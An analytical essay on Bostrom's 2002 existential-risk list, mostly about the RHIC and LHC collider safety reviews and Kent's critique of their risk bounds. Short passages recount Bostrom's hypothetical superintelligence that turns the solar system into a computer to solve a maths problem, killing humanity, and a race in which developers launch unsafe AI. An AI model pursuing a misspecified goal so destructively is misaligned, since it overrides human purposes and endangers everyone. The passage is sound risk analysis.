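# Collider disasters and superintelligence in Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, and what collider safety reviews offer AI risk assessment

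## What Bostrom's 2002 paper says about accelerators and superintelligence

An existential risk is a danger that could end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in a 2002 paper, which listed such dangers, including an accident at a particle accelerator and a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. Physicists had already published technical work on the accelerator risk. Accelerators collide beams of particles moving at close to the speed of light, and a new one, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States, was going to collide gold nuclei at a higher total energy than any existing machine. In 1999 two groups of physicists argued that it could not destroy the Earth. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, replied in 2000 that their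 risk figures were far from small enough. People later had similar fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Few other scientists have had to argue in advance that an experiment would not destroy the planet, so the debate is an obvious place to look for guidance on assessing the risk from advanced AI.

### The definition and the ranking

Bostrom (2002) begins *Existential Risks* by classifying risks by how many people they threaten, how badly they would affect each person, and how probable they are. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...".

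That last clause covers disasters that people survive, and Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues but humankind permanently loses the chance to become "posthuman", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and longer lives. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but changes gradually and irreversibly until the things humans value have vanished or nearly vanished.

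He lists eleven bangs, roughly from the most to the least probable:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans unknowingly live
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo")
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
9. Naturally occurring disease
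10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom calls the order of his list rough and offers it as a basis for discussion. He gives no probability for any single entry, but he thinks it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all the risks combined below 25 percent. The list would look the same whether superintelligence, in fourth place, were twice as probable as a physics disaster or a million times as probable.

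The low end of the ranking is a little odd. Bostrom says a body at least a kilometer wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, yet he ranks asteroid strikes two places below physics disasters that he says current theory seems to rule out. His reason becomes clear only at the end of the physics entry.

### The superintelligence entry

Bostrom's entry on superintelligence is a single short paragraph. It describes a scenario in which people create the first superintelligent entity and mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. Bostrom states that he is assuming its intellectual advantage would give it the power to do so.

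Bostrom's example of the mistake is raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. An agent pursues a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only because it serves a higher goal. Someone tells the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it obeys by converting the whole solar system into an enormous computer, which kills the person who asked. The natural reading, which Bostrom does not spell out, is that solving the problem should have been a subgoal serving human purposes, but the machine treats it as a supergoal. The machine needs no hostility to humans to do this. In a footnote, Bostrom dismisses a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability as extremely improbable. He refers readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 text *Friendly AI 0.9* for further analysis.

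Superintelligence appears again among the shrieks, where a badly programmed one takes over and carries out its faulty goals. The two entries are hard to separate, because Bostrom implies in another footnote that a superintelligence might itself count as a form of posthumanity, unless it was very limited. If so, a machine that killed everyone and carried on calculating would not have ended Earth-originating intelligent life, and the mathematical disaster would arguably be a shriek. It would be an existential disaster in either category. Fourth place among the bangs covers only part of the danger Bostrom saw in superintelligence, and he thought the shrieks as a group had substantial probability.

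### The physics entry, step by step

Bostrom introduces physics disasters as modern relatives of the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He names three.

The first scenario is vacuum decay. Empty space might be metastable, meaning that it is not in its lowest possible energy state but stays as it is unless something tips it into a lower one. Bostrom reports speculation that a future accelerator experiment could do this. A bubble of the new vacuum would then expand at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached. Euronews (2018) compared the process to a lake freezing over from one spot, but with a new kind of space, with new laws of physics, spreading instead of ice. The astrophysicist Katie Mack, quoted in the article, knew of no mechanism by which a particle experiment could reach the necessary energies. For Bostrom, vacuum decay is also an unusually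 clear case of extinction because nobody would survive it, whereas some people might survive a nuclear war.

Strangelets are hypothetical small lumps of matter made of up, down and strange quarks, whereas ordinary nuclei are made of only up and down quarks. A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable, and negatively charged so that it attracted the positively charged nuclei around it. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who wrote that a newly formed strangelet could engulf nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Nobody had observed strange matter by the time that article appeared.

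The last of the three is a miniature black hole that sinks to the center of the Earth and starts to swallow the planet.

Bostrom then gives two reasons not to worry and qualifies both. These outcomes seem impossible according to the best current theories, but physicists run the experiments precisely because they do not know what will happen. He finds it more reassuring that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already produce collisions with far higher energy densities than accelerators do. However, he adds that factors other than energy density may matter, and that future experiments could combine them in new ways.

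Bostrom's main worry is about disasters no one has thought of yet. Physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so even if every disaster imagined so far were impossible, there could be others "waiting to be uncovered". The three mechanisms are only illustrations, and a proof that strangelets cannot exist would hardly change the entry's ranking. This worry about unknown disasters is why the entry can rank above asteroids, and probably also why it comes directly after "something unforeseen", which it closely resembles.

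The argument from unknown dangers is hard to answer, but that is partly a weakness, since it applies to almost any experiment that breaks new ground and gives no idea of how large the risk is. The cosmic-ray comparison partly answers it. If the same collisions have already happened in nature, then the mechanisms nobody has imagined have been tested too. But the comparison covers unknown dangers only if the natural collisions are similar in every way that matters, so Bostrom's brief doubt about energy density is more important than it looks.

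### What Bostrom cites, and what he leaves out

The physics entry relies on three works. For vacuum decay, Bostrom cites a 1980 paper by Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia. For strangelets and black holes, he cites *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, a 1999 paper by Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz. He cites that paper again for the cosmic-ray comparison, along with a 1982 paper by Michael Turner and Frank Wilczek on whether our vacuum is metastable. The entry does not name RHIC.

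Bostrom's 104 references include nothing by Kent. They also omit the Brookhaven review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek. Both Kent's critique and the review were public before 2002. The review was not obscure, since *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography from 2002, lists it as an officially commissioned study.

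The omission matters because the Brookhaven reviewers had a reply to the worry about unimagined dangers. They thought it reasonable to assume that the laws of physics do not break down in bizarre ways in conditions only slightly different from those already explored. They also pointed out that no one can put a limit on the risk if worst cases may rest on arbitrarily poor physics. That seems right, but theorists sometimes have to revise assumptions they thought were safe. Wilczek had given theoretical reasons why accelerators of the day could not make black holes, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. No disaster followed, but this is the kind of surprise Bostrom had in mind.

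### How an impossible event can be a risk

Bostrom can list events that physics may forbid because he judges risk by what people know about the world. He calls this subjective risk, as distinct from objective risk, which depends on how the world really is. He holds that decisions have to rest on subjective risk, in the form of the best current estimate of the objective facts. For example, he counts the first atomic test as an existential risk that people really ran. Physicists now know that the test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but given what was known at the time, it was reasonable to assign that outcome some probability.

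It follows, though Bostrom does not say so, that a good safety analysis can lower the risk of an experiment without changing the experiment, and that finding a flaw in the analysis can raise the risk again.

### Two accidents compared

In both disasters, people cause harm unintentionally while doing something for an ordinary scientific or practical reason, and the first failure leaves no chance to try again. Bostrom says trial and error cannot work for existential risks in general, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention in advance.

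The support behind them is very different. Physicists can set a proposed collision against a theory that has passed many experimental tests, and against a natural record of similar collisions. Their theory indicates that the named disasters will not happen, and the remaining doubt is about the theory and the comparison. Bostrom's superintelligence has neither. He offers a thought experiment about a machine that did not exist, with its power to kill taken as an assumption. No established theory made the disaster likely, but none excluded it, and I suspect — 

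though Bostrom gives no reasons for the order — that this is why it ranks four places higher.

Bostrom also gives opposite advice on accelerators and superintelligence. For physics, he suggests a public watchdog with the authority to commission reviews of hazardous experiments in advance, since the existing reviews were ad hoc and often relied on researchers with a personal stake in going ahead. He wants superintelligence early because he thinks that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology.

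### What became of the physics example

Bostrom returned to accelerators in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), written with the physicist Max Tegmark. They point out a flaw in the argument that cosmic catastrophes must be rare because the Earth has survived for so long. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg remark that by 2005 RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report.

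Tegmark and Bostrom get around the problem by using the Earth's age. They assume that catastrophes sterilize any given region of space at a constant rate, once every τ years on average, so the probability that a region survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They infer with 99.9 percent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years, which makes the natural rate at most about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per year. They also rely on the Brookhaven review's finding that natural events would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators. The annual risk from accelerators is then at most 10⁻¹², which they call "reassuringly small".

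Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that the Earth's formation date is not evidence about catastrophes that can only destroy a planet once it exists. This objection largely doesn't apply to the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which uses the formation date only for vacuum decay, since vacuum decay would also destroy a region before any planet formed there. It is harder to answer Kent's point that, on sufficiently conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven reviewers' argument supports a factor of ten rather than a thousand, which would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰. He also denied that 10⁻¹² would be reassuring.

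Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaces bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with what he calls an improved classification scheme. Its four classes are human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Colliders also appear in his work after the 2002 paper. *The future of humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) names them alongside nuclear weapons and designer pathogens as novel things that civilization is introducing into the world.

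Collider disasters have a more precise role in Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which sorts the ways a new technology could devastate civilization. One type is a technology with a hidden risk, which people would choose to use even if they were well coordinated, and which then destroys them through bad luck. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a modern physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. This time he cites the Brookhaven review, and he says that by its analysis the chance of such an outcome is completely negligible. He thinks that if one happened anyway, a hidden flaw in the analysis would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck. He compares this to the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium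 would not contribute.

Bostrom mentions superintelligence in a footnote to the same 2019 discussion, under a different type. He imagines a race in which the leading developer must either launch an AI before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. In 2002 he had treated both disasters as simple mistakes. In 2019 he still treated the strangelet disaster as a mistake, but the AI disaster could now come from developers who saw the danger and had strong incentives to go ahead.

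## The physicists' case that colliders are safe

The public scare about RHIC began with a letter to *Scientific American*. The magazine had described the new collider in March 1999, and in July it printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who asked whether the machine might create a miniature black hole. Frank Wilczek replied that it could not. But he called strangelets a respectable speculation and compared the feared chain reaction to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes water on contact, though he dismissed that disaster as implausible too. On July 18 the London *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth". One reporter then asked, apparently in earnest, whether a black hole from the collider had swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane, according to a *Newsday* story that Held (1999) passed on to a physics mailing list in *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?*.

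Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, announced the next day that there was "no chance" of a disaster and said he had asked experts to gather the safety arguments into one report. He wanted physicists from outside the laboratory, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999), and he was already organizing the committee when the newspaper story appeared. Robert Jaffe chaired it and Wilczek was a member. The committee was to write up a conclusion that Marburger had already announced, which is an awkward way to start an inquiry but does not make the arguments wrong.

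Physicists had theoretical reasons to think that collider collisions would not make anything dangerous, and cosmic rays had already caused vast numbers of similar collisions without visible harm.

### What theory rules out

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* briefly considered whether a gold-gold collision could create a black hole. The reviewers imagined all the collision's energy squeezed into the smallest volume the collision could define, and got 10⁻²² on a scale where 1 means a black hole. This calculation assumes that gravity works the same way at tiny distances as at large ones, an assumption the LHC reviewers later had to do without.

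The reviewers also thought people were worrying about the wrong kind of energy. RHIC's total collision energy would be a record, but a batter hitting a fastball involves far more. To trigger something exotic, the energy has to be concentrated in a tiny volume, and other machines had already collided individual quarks at higher energies than RHIC would. RHIC's novelty was that hundreds of quarks would collide at once, so the reviewers spent most of their effort on strangelets, which need many quarks.

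A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb it. That would make it positive, so it would capture electrons until it was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. The reviewers knew of no absolute barrier to this growth once it had started. A positively charged strangelet would just surround itself with electrons, as an ordinary nucleus does, and stay harmless. So the theoretical case is that the process could never begin, because it needs four things to be true:

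1. Strange matter must be stable in bulk without the crushing pressure found inside a neutron star. Searches had found no stable strange matter anywhere, and rough calculations made it unlikely, though not impossible.
2. Very small lumps must last long enough to do harm, since a collision could only make small ones. Surface effects make light nuclei less stable than iron, and they should make small strangelets unstable too.
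3. The stable form must have a negative charge. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which leaves it positive. Stronger forces between the quarks could reverse this, but they would also tend to pull the lump apart.
4. A heavy-ion collision must be able to make one. Strangelets are cold and loosely bound, while the collisions are extremely hot, so the reviewers repeat a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace.

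The reviewers put a number on the last condition. Experiments at an older Brookhaven accelerator, the AGS, had shown that each extra proton or neutron added to a clump of matter makes the clump about 50 times rarer. The reviewers took each strange quark to cost another factor of five. A typical dangerous strangelet would have the mass of 20 protons and contain 22 strange quarks. Starting from a deuteron (one proton and one neutron), which nearly every collision makes, the sum is

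0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision.

RHIC was going to produce about 2×10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making even one such strangelet was about 2×10⁻³⁵. The reviewers considered this a generous overestimate because it assumes that the clump always turns into quark matter. They also expected strangelets to be rarer at higher energies, which would make the older, lower-energy machines riskier than RHIC.

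The safety arguments look less independent than the reviewers suggest. The reviewers say that several independent arguments would have to fail together for a disaster to happen, but the conditions on stability and charge all depend on rough models of quark matter, because nobody could calculate its properties reliably from the underlying theory. The production estimate is better supported, since it extrapolates from measured collisions.

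### Counting collisions in the sky

For vacuum decay, the reviewers relied on a calculation that Piet Hut and Martin Rees made in 1983, because they did not think theory alone could give a compelling bound. If N similar collisions have already happened in nature without a disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably no more than about 1/N, and n new collisions add a risk of at most about n/N.

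A vacuum bubble spreads at the speed of light, so every collision in Earth's past light cone counts, meaning every place and time from which light could have reached us by now. Hut and Rees found about 10⁴⁷ collisions there comparable to RHIC's. The bound is then

2×10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2×10⁻³⁶.

That bound is for iron nuclei. RHIC would use gold, and nuclei that heavy are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Because a gold-gold collision needs two of them, the bound weakens by a factor of 10¹⁰, to 2×10⁻²⁶. The reviewers remarked that this bound could be wrong by many more orders of magnitude and still be reassuring.

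Theory has not become much more comforting since then. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 specialists whether our vacuum is metastable, and the 20 who replied gave an average probability of 45.6 percent. Many pointed out that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts a metastable vacuum when extrapolated far beyond tested energies. Eleven of the 20 saw no chance that even arbitrarily advanced technology could set off vacuum decay, and some argued that nature would have done it already. The survey is small, and Stone and colleagues say that it has no bearing on existing or planned colliders, but it does suggest that the case for collider safety depends mostly on the cosmic-ray count.

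### The Moon, and why the CERN theorists distrusted it

For strangelets, the reviewers could use a nearer target, the Moon. It has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its iron-bearing surface directly. Iron nuclei at AGS energies or above strike iron nuclei there about 6×10¹⁰ times a second, or about 10²⁸ times in five billion years. If one of those collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would have turned into strange matter by now.

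The flaw in the argument from the Moon's survival is its assumption that a strangelet made there would come to rest intact. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever the collision makes tends to fly onward at close to the speed of light. A strangelet should be about as fragile as a nucleus, and above roughly a tenth of the speed of light it would probably break up when it hit something. RHIC's beams would meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet made there could be almost motionless and would stop intact in the surrounding equipment. Billions of years of harmless collisions on the Moon might therefore not be evidence that RHIC is safe.

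The problem is severe. According to the Brookhaven review, a typical dangerous strangelet survives being stopped in lunar soil with probability e^(−350(γ−1)), where γ measures speed and equals 1 at rest. At 14 percent of the speed of light, the probability is about 3 percent. A strangelet produced at rest relative to the center of mass of a RHIC-like collision on the Moon would have a γ of around 100, so its chance of survival would be effectively zero.

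The CERN theorists assumed as a worst case that strangelets form only in the middle, though they called this completely contrary to conventional expectation. The reviewers thought the assumption impossible to justify, and preferred a model in which some strangelets come out slowly enough to survive on the Moon. With that model, iron collisions at AGS energies limit the risk over RHIC's lifetime to 2×10⁻¹¹, but gold cosmic rays hitting iron at RHIC's own energy give a limit of 1, which is no limit. The Moon is therefore strong evidence only if one accepts that iron is a fair substitute for gold and that lower energies are at least as dangerous.

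### From colliding cosmic rays to supernovae

Dar and colleagues looked for natural head-on collisions between nuclei, like those in a collider. Cosmic rays occasionally hit each other in interstellar space, and in a small fraction of these collisions the two nuclei have nearly equal energies and nearly opposite directions. A strangelet made in such a collision would be slow enough to survive.

They counted only collisions between lead nuclei, which are similar to gold nuclei, at or above RHIC's energy. Let p be the probability that one of these collisions makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Over ten billion years, these collisions would have produced about 10⁻⁴¹ p strangelets in each cubic centimeter of the galaxy. Magnetic fields would hold the strangelets near where they formed while interstellar gas slowed them down.

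Eventually some of that gas collapses into stars. A star like the Sun gathers up the contents of about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimeters, so it would contain 10⁵⁷ × 10⁻⁴¹ p = 10¹⁶ p strangelets on average. A strangelet inside a star would consume it, releasing about a hundred times as much energy as the light and motion of a supernova. Astronomers would notice. A typical galaxy has about 2.5×10¹⁰ stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and the theorists allowed strangelets to add at most half as many again. This gives

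(2.5×10¹⁰ stars × 10¹⁶ p) ÷ 10¹⁰ years < 2.5 per 1,000 years,

and therefore p < 10⁻¹⁹.

If strangelets consume stars too slowly to look like supernovae, the stars being consumed would together outshine the normal ones, and the theorists got the same limit from the brightness of galaxies. At 2×10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is below 2×10⁻⁹ per year, or 2×10⁻⁸ over ten years. They concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, the time it would take to make one dangerous strangelet if p were exactly at the limit.

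The supernova argument needs much less theory about how strangelets form than the lunar one does, but it needs them to last. The Brookhaven review notes that a strangelet might live long enough to come to rest and start growing at RHIC, yet decay in space long before a star could sweep it up. The supernova limit would then disappear, while the lunar argument would be unaffected. Each argument therefore covers a case the other misses, but neither rules out a strangelet that is both short-lived and made only at rest. The reviewers thought such a strangelet highly contrived, but they admitted that observation alone gives no fully satisfactory limit under worst-case assumptions, and they rested their case mainly on theory.

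The supernova limit also gets weaker as collider energy increases. High-energy cosmic rays are rare, and a head-on collision needs two of them, so the number of natural collisions falls roughly as the energy to the power 3.2. The LHC was going to collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and Dar and colleagues calculated that this would make the safety margin 30³·² ≈ 53,000 times smaller. They did not convert this into a risk, but they expected about as many heavy-ion collisions per year as at RHIC, so the bound on the risk from ten years at the LHC would be around one in a thousand.

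That figure is an upper bound on the risk, and it would be unacceptable as an estimate. The bound is higher when fewer comparable collisions have occurred in nature, even if the experiment is no more dangerous. The theorists advised improving the limit before the LHC's heavy-ion experiments. If iron collisions produce strangelets as readily as lead collisions do, the bound improves by about 11 orders of magnitude, but this assumption relies on some of the theory they had tried to avoid.

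### Can survivors learn from survival?

The calculations above use survival as evidence of safety, but Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers always find that their own planet has survived. This objection is strongest for vacuum decay. Astronomers can't watch a bubble destroy a distant galaxy, because the bubble would reach us at the same time as the light from the event. The objection therefore applies in full to Hut and Rees's 10⁴⁷ harmless collisions.

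The supernova argument largely avoids this problem, since a strangelet that destroyed a distant star would leave people on Earth alive to see the explosion. The Moon argument probably avoids it only in part. The Moon's conversion into strange matter would not obviously have killed everyone on Earth, unless it threw out strangelets that started the same process here. Tegmark and Bostrom consider this kind of spread between planets and answer it by pointing to intact planets around other stars and to stars more than ten billion years old.

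For vacuum decay, the remaining risk, they rely on the upper bound of about one catastrophe per billion years that they derived from the Earth's late formation. Kent withdrew his 2005 comment on their paper within days, so it should not count as a standing objection.

Their annual limit of 10⁻¹² for accelerators looks far weaker than Hut and Rees's figure, mostly because it includes a cautious factor of a thousand. Their limit of one catastrophe per 1.1 billion years would allow about a dozen since the Big Bang, or at most about a dozen in Hut and Rees's count of 10⁴⁷ collisions. If the rate has been steady, the selection effect weakens Hut and Rees's bound by a factor of only about twelve.

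### The LHC reviews

CERN published a safety study of the LHC in 2003 and commissioned an update before the machine started. Ellis, Giudice and three colleagues wrote the update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). Four of the five worked in CERN's own theory division. They calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programs on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10³¹ in the visible universe.

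Black holes had become a harder question since 1999 because some theories give space extra dimensions, in which gravity becomes strong at very short distances. If those theories are right, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly through a quantum effect called Hawking radiation, but no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore assumed that black holes don't evaporate and asked what stable ones would do.

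If black holes kept an electric charge, the Earth would stop the lighter ones made by cosmic rays and the Sun would stop the heavier ones, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged holes are harmless. Neutral holes made by cosmic rays would be moving fast enough to pass straight through, whereas the LHC could make slow ones that stay in the Earth. The same difference had undermined the lunar argument.

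White dwarfs solve this problem because the heavier ones are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. These dead stars pack about the mass of the Sun into the volume of the Earth. Giddings and Mangano considered the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an atom is roughly one ångström across), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun died. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the star.

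Neutron stars are denser still, but their strong magnetic fields slow incoming cosmic rays, so many collisions would fall short of LHC energies. Giddings and Mangano found ways around this, though they did not regard them as certain. For example, a cosmic ray could hit a companion star and make a neutral black hole that flies on into the neutron star. White dwarfs can also have strong magnetic fields, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, explains that the argument depended on eight observed ones with a suitable mass, magnetic field and age.

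To assess the strangelet risk, Ellis and colleagues used data from RHIC, which the 1999 reviewers did not have. The mix of particles matched a simple thermal model at about 1.6 trillion degrees, far too hot for most strangelets to hold together. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, fitted the same model as collisions between gold nuclei. The particles' speeds were also spread at least as broadly as the lunar argument had assumed. These results support the assumptions that the CERN theorists had refused to make, though they come from ordinary particles, since there were no strangelets to measure. They also suggest that the LHC is even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. The head-on cosmic-ray bound is much weaker at LHC energies, and this evidence did much to make up for that.

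### The record since

A federal court dismissed a last-minute lawsuit against RHIC in 2000, and the machine began colliding nuclei that summer. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SBU Professor, Historian, Puts “Doomsday” Scenarios in Perspective* quotes John Ellis's prediction that the LHC would make "even fewer strangelets than what RHIC has not produced". Neither collider has caused a disaster.

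Physicists had expected RHIC's collisions to produce a gas of quarks and gluons, but by 2005 they had concluded that the collisions produced a nearly perfect liquid, as CERN Courier's *Final collisions for the RHIC* (2026) recounts. The theory was wrong about the main thing RHIC was built to study, though the error caused no harm.

The collider also ran for much longer than the ten years assumed in the 1999 calculations, and at higher collision rates than it was originally designed for. Each bound grows in proportion to the number of collisions, so the bounds for the machine's whole life are higher than those figures. The increase makes no practical difference to the 2×10⁻²⁶ bound and a little difference to the 2×10⁻⁸ bound. The absence of a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than the detector data, because nobody would have survived a disaster to report it.

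RHIC's last beams, of oxygen nuclei, collided on February 6, 2026, at the end of its 25th run. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026), one detector recorded 40 billion snapshots of gold collisions in that run alone, a fifth of the collisions that the safety reviewers had expected in ten years. Brookhaven closed RHIC to make way for the Electron-Ion Collider, which will reuse its tunnel and one of its rings. The new collider should cost $2.8 billion and start scientific work by the mid-2030s, according to Physics Today's *A collider conversion* (2026).

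## Kent's objection that the risk bounds were not small enough

Both groups of physicists claimed in 1999 that the bounds they had worked out from the Moon and from supernovae were reassuring even without theoretical arguments. Adrian Kent disputes this claim in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). He gives no estimate of the risk that RHIC would destroy the Earth, and he remarks that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. He also passes no judgment on whether the theoretical arguments are good enough by themselves.

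That claim makes sense only if someone has decided how small a bound needs to be. Kent found no serious attempt to work this out, only a limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb.

### Expected deaths

Kent's test is to suppose that the risk is exactly as high as the bound permits, and then to ask whether people would still go ahead. Such small probabilities are hard to judge, so he multiplies them by the 6 billion people then alive, which gives the expected deaths. For the supernova bound over RHIC's planned ten years,

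2×10⁻⁸ × 6×10⁹ = 120.

The Brookhaven reviewers' lunar bounds vary much more, depending on which natural collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's.

| Natural collisions behind the bound | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, on the Moon, at the older AGS accelerator's energies | 2×10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Lead on lead, in space, at RHIC's energy (the supernova bound) | 2×10⁻⁸ | 120 |
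| Very heavy nuclei on iron, on the Moon, at AGS energies | 2×10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Kent needs two assumptions to compare a tiny chance of killing everyone with the certain loss of 120 people. One is that a disaster that kills a million times as many people is at least a million times as bad. The other is that a gamble is no better than the average of its outcomes, which is the usual reason for buying insurance. If both hold, a risk at the supernova bound is at least as bad as an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Kent guesses that most people would set the limit for RHIC somewhere below ten deaths, and he thinks it clear that the project would never have won political approval if it were certain to kill 120.

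The figure of 120 is an upper limit on the expected number of deaths, not a forecast, and it would be the same if the true risk were zero. The calculation therefore shows only that the bound alone cannot establish that the risk is small enough.

### How small is small enough?

Kent looked for a standard that governments already applied to other dangers, and he found one in British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing risks until the annual chance of serious harm was below one in a million. The accidents it had in mind would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent takes five as a round figure and scales the limit to the whole population:

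(10⁻⁶ × 5) ÷ (6×10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

The supernova bound, at 2×10⁻⁹ per year, is about two million times too high.

This counts only people alive now. If humanity could last as long as the Earth, about a billion more years, with 10 billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, then destroying the planet would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. Kent calls this step controversial in many ways and asks who would be harmed by the loss of future lives. He finds some support in the Board's rule that future people deserve at least as much protection as present ones. The rule supports him less than it seems to, because it protects people who will one day live near the waste, and after an extinction there would be nobody to protect.

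These limits are strict but possible to meet. The revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argues that the supernova bound should be about 10⁻²¹ over RHIC's life, assuming that iron makes strangelets nearly as well as gold does and that lower energies are at least as dangerous. If both assumptions hold, the bound is far below Kent's limit for present lives and roughly at his limit for future ones.

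### The "comfortable margin of error"

The lunar bounds in the first version of the Brookhaven review, from October 1999, were ten times weaker than those in the table. For iron collisions at RHIC's energy, the reviewers' figures implied a bound of about 1 in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent thought this description so obviously wrong that it must have come from a confusion, and in a note added in 2015 he guessed what the confusion was.

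The reviewers had found that if RHIC were going to make one dangerous strangelet during its lifetime, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 that survived on the Moon. The Moon still exists, but its chance of escaping all of them would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

This rules out a near-certain disaster at RHIC, but nobody was worried about one. If the risk is r, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is 10,000r, and the Moon's chance of survival is e^(−10,000r). At a risk of 1 in 10,000, that chance is e⁻¹, or 37 percent, so the Moon's survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. At 95 percent confidence, we can exclude only risks above about 3 in 10,000.

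Dar and colleagues had made a related mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent told them in January 2000 that their bound allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth during such a run. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, the chance of making at least one dangerous strangelet in that time would be 63 percent.

The Brookhaven reviewers accepted the criticism. In their revised version, from May 2000, they dropped the remark about a comfortable margin and thanked Kent for correspondence on risk analysis. They improved the lunar bounds by a factor of ten, because many strangelets made at RHIC would also break up before coming to rest. They now said they were not trying to decide what risk would be acceptable. They no longer treated the cosmic-ray calculations as central, and they rested their case on theory.

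Kent considered this an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. He conceded that a case resting on theory may well be defensible, but the public had heard a different case. As he understood it, the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven had used it to reassure the public. He knew of no attempt to seek authorization again or to tell the press that the case had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

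### The replies

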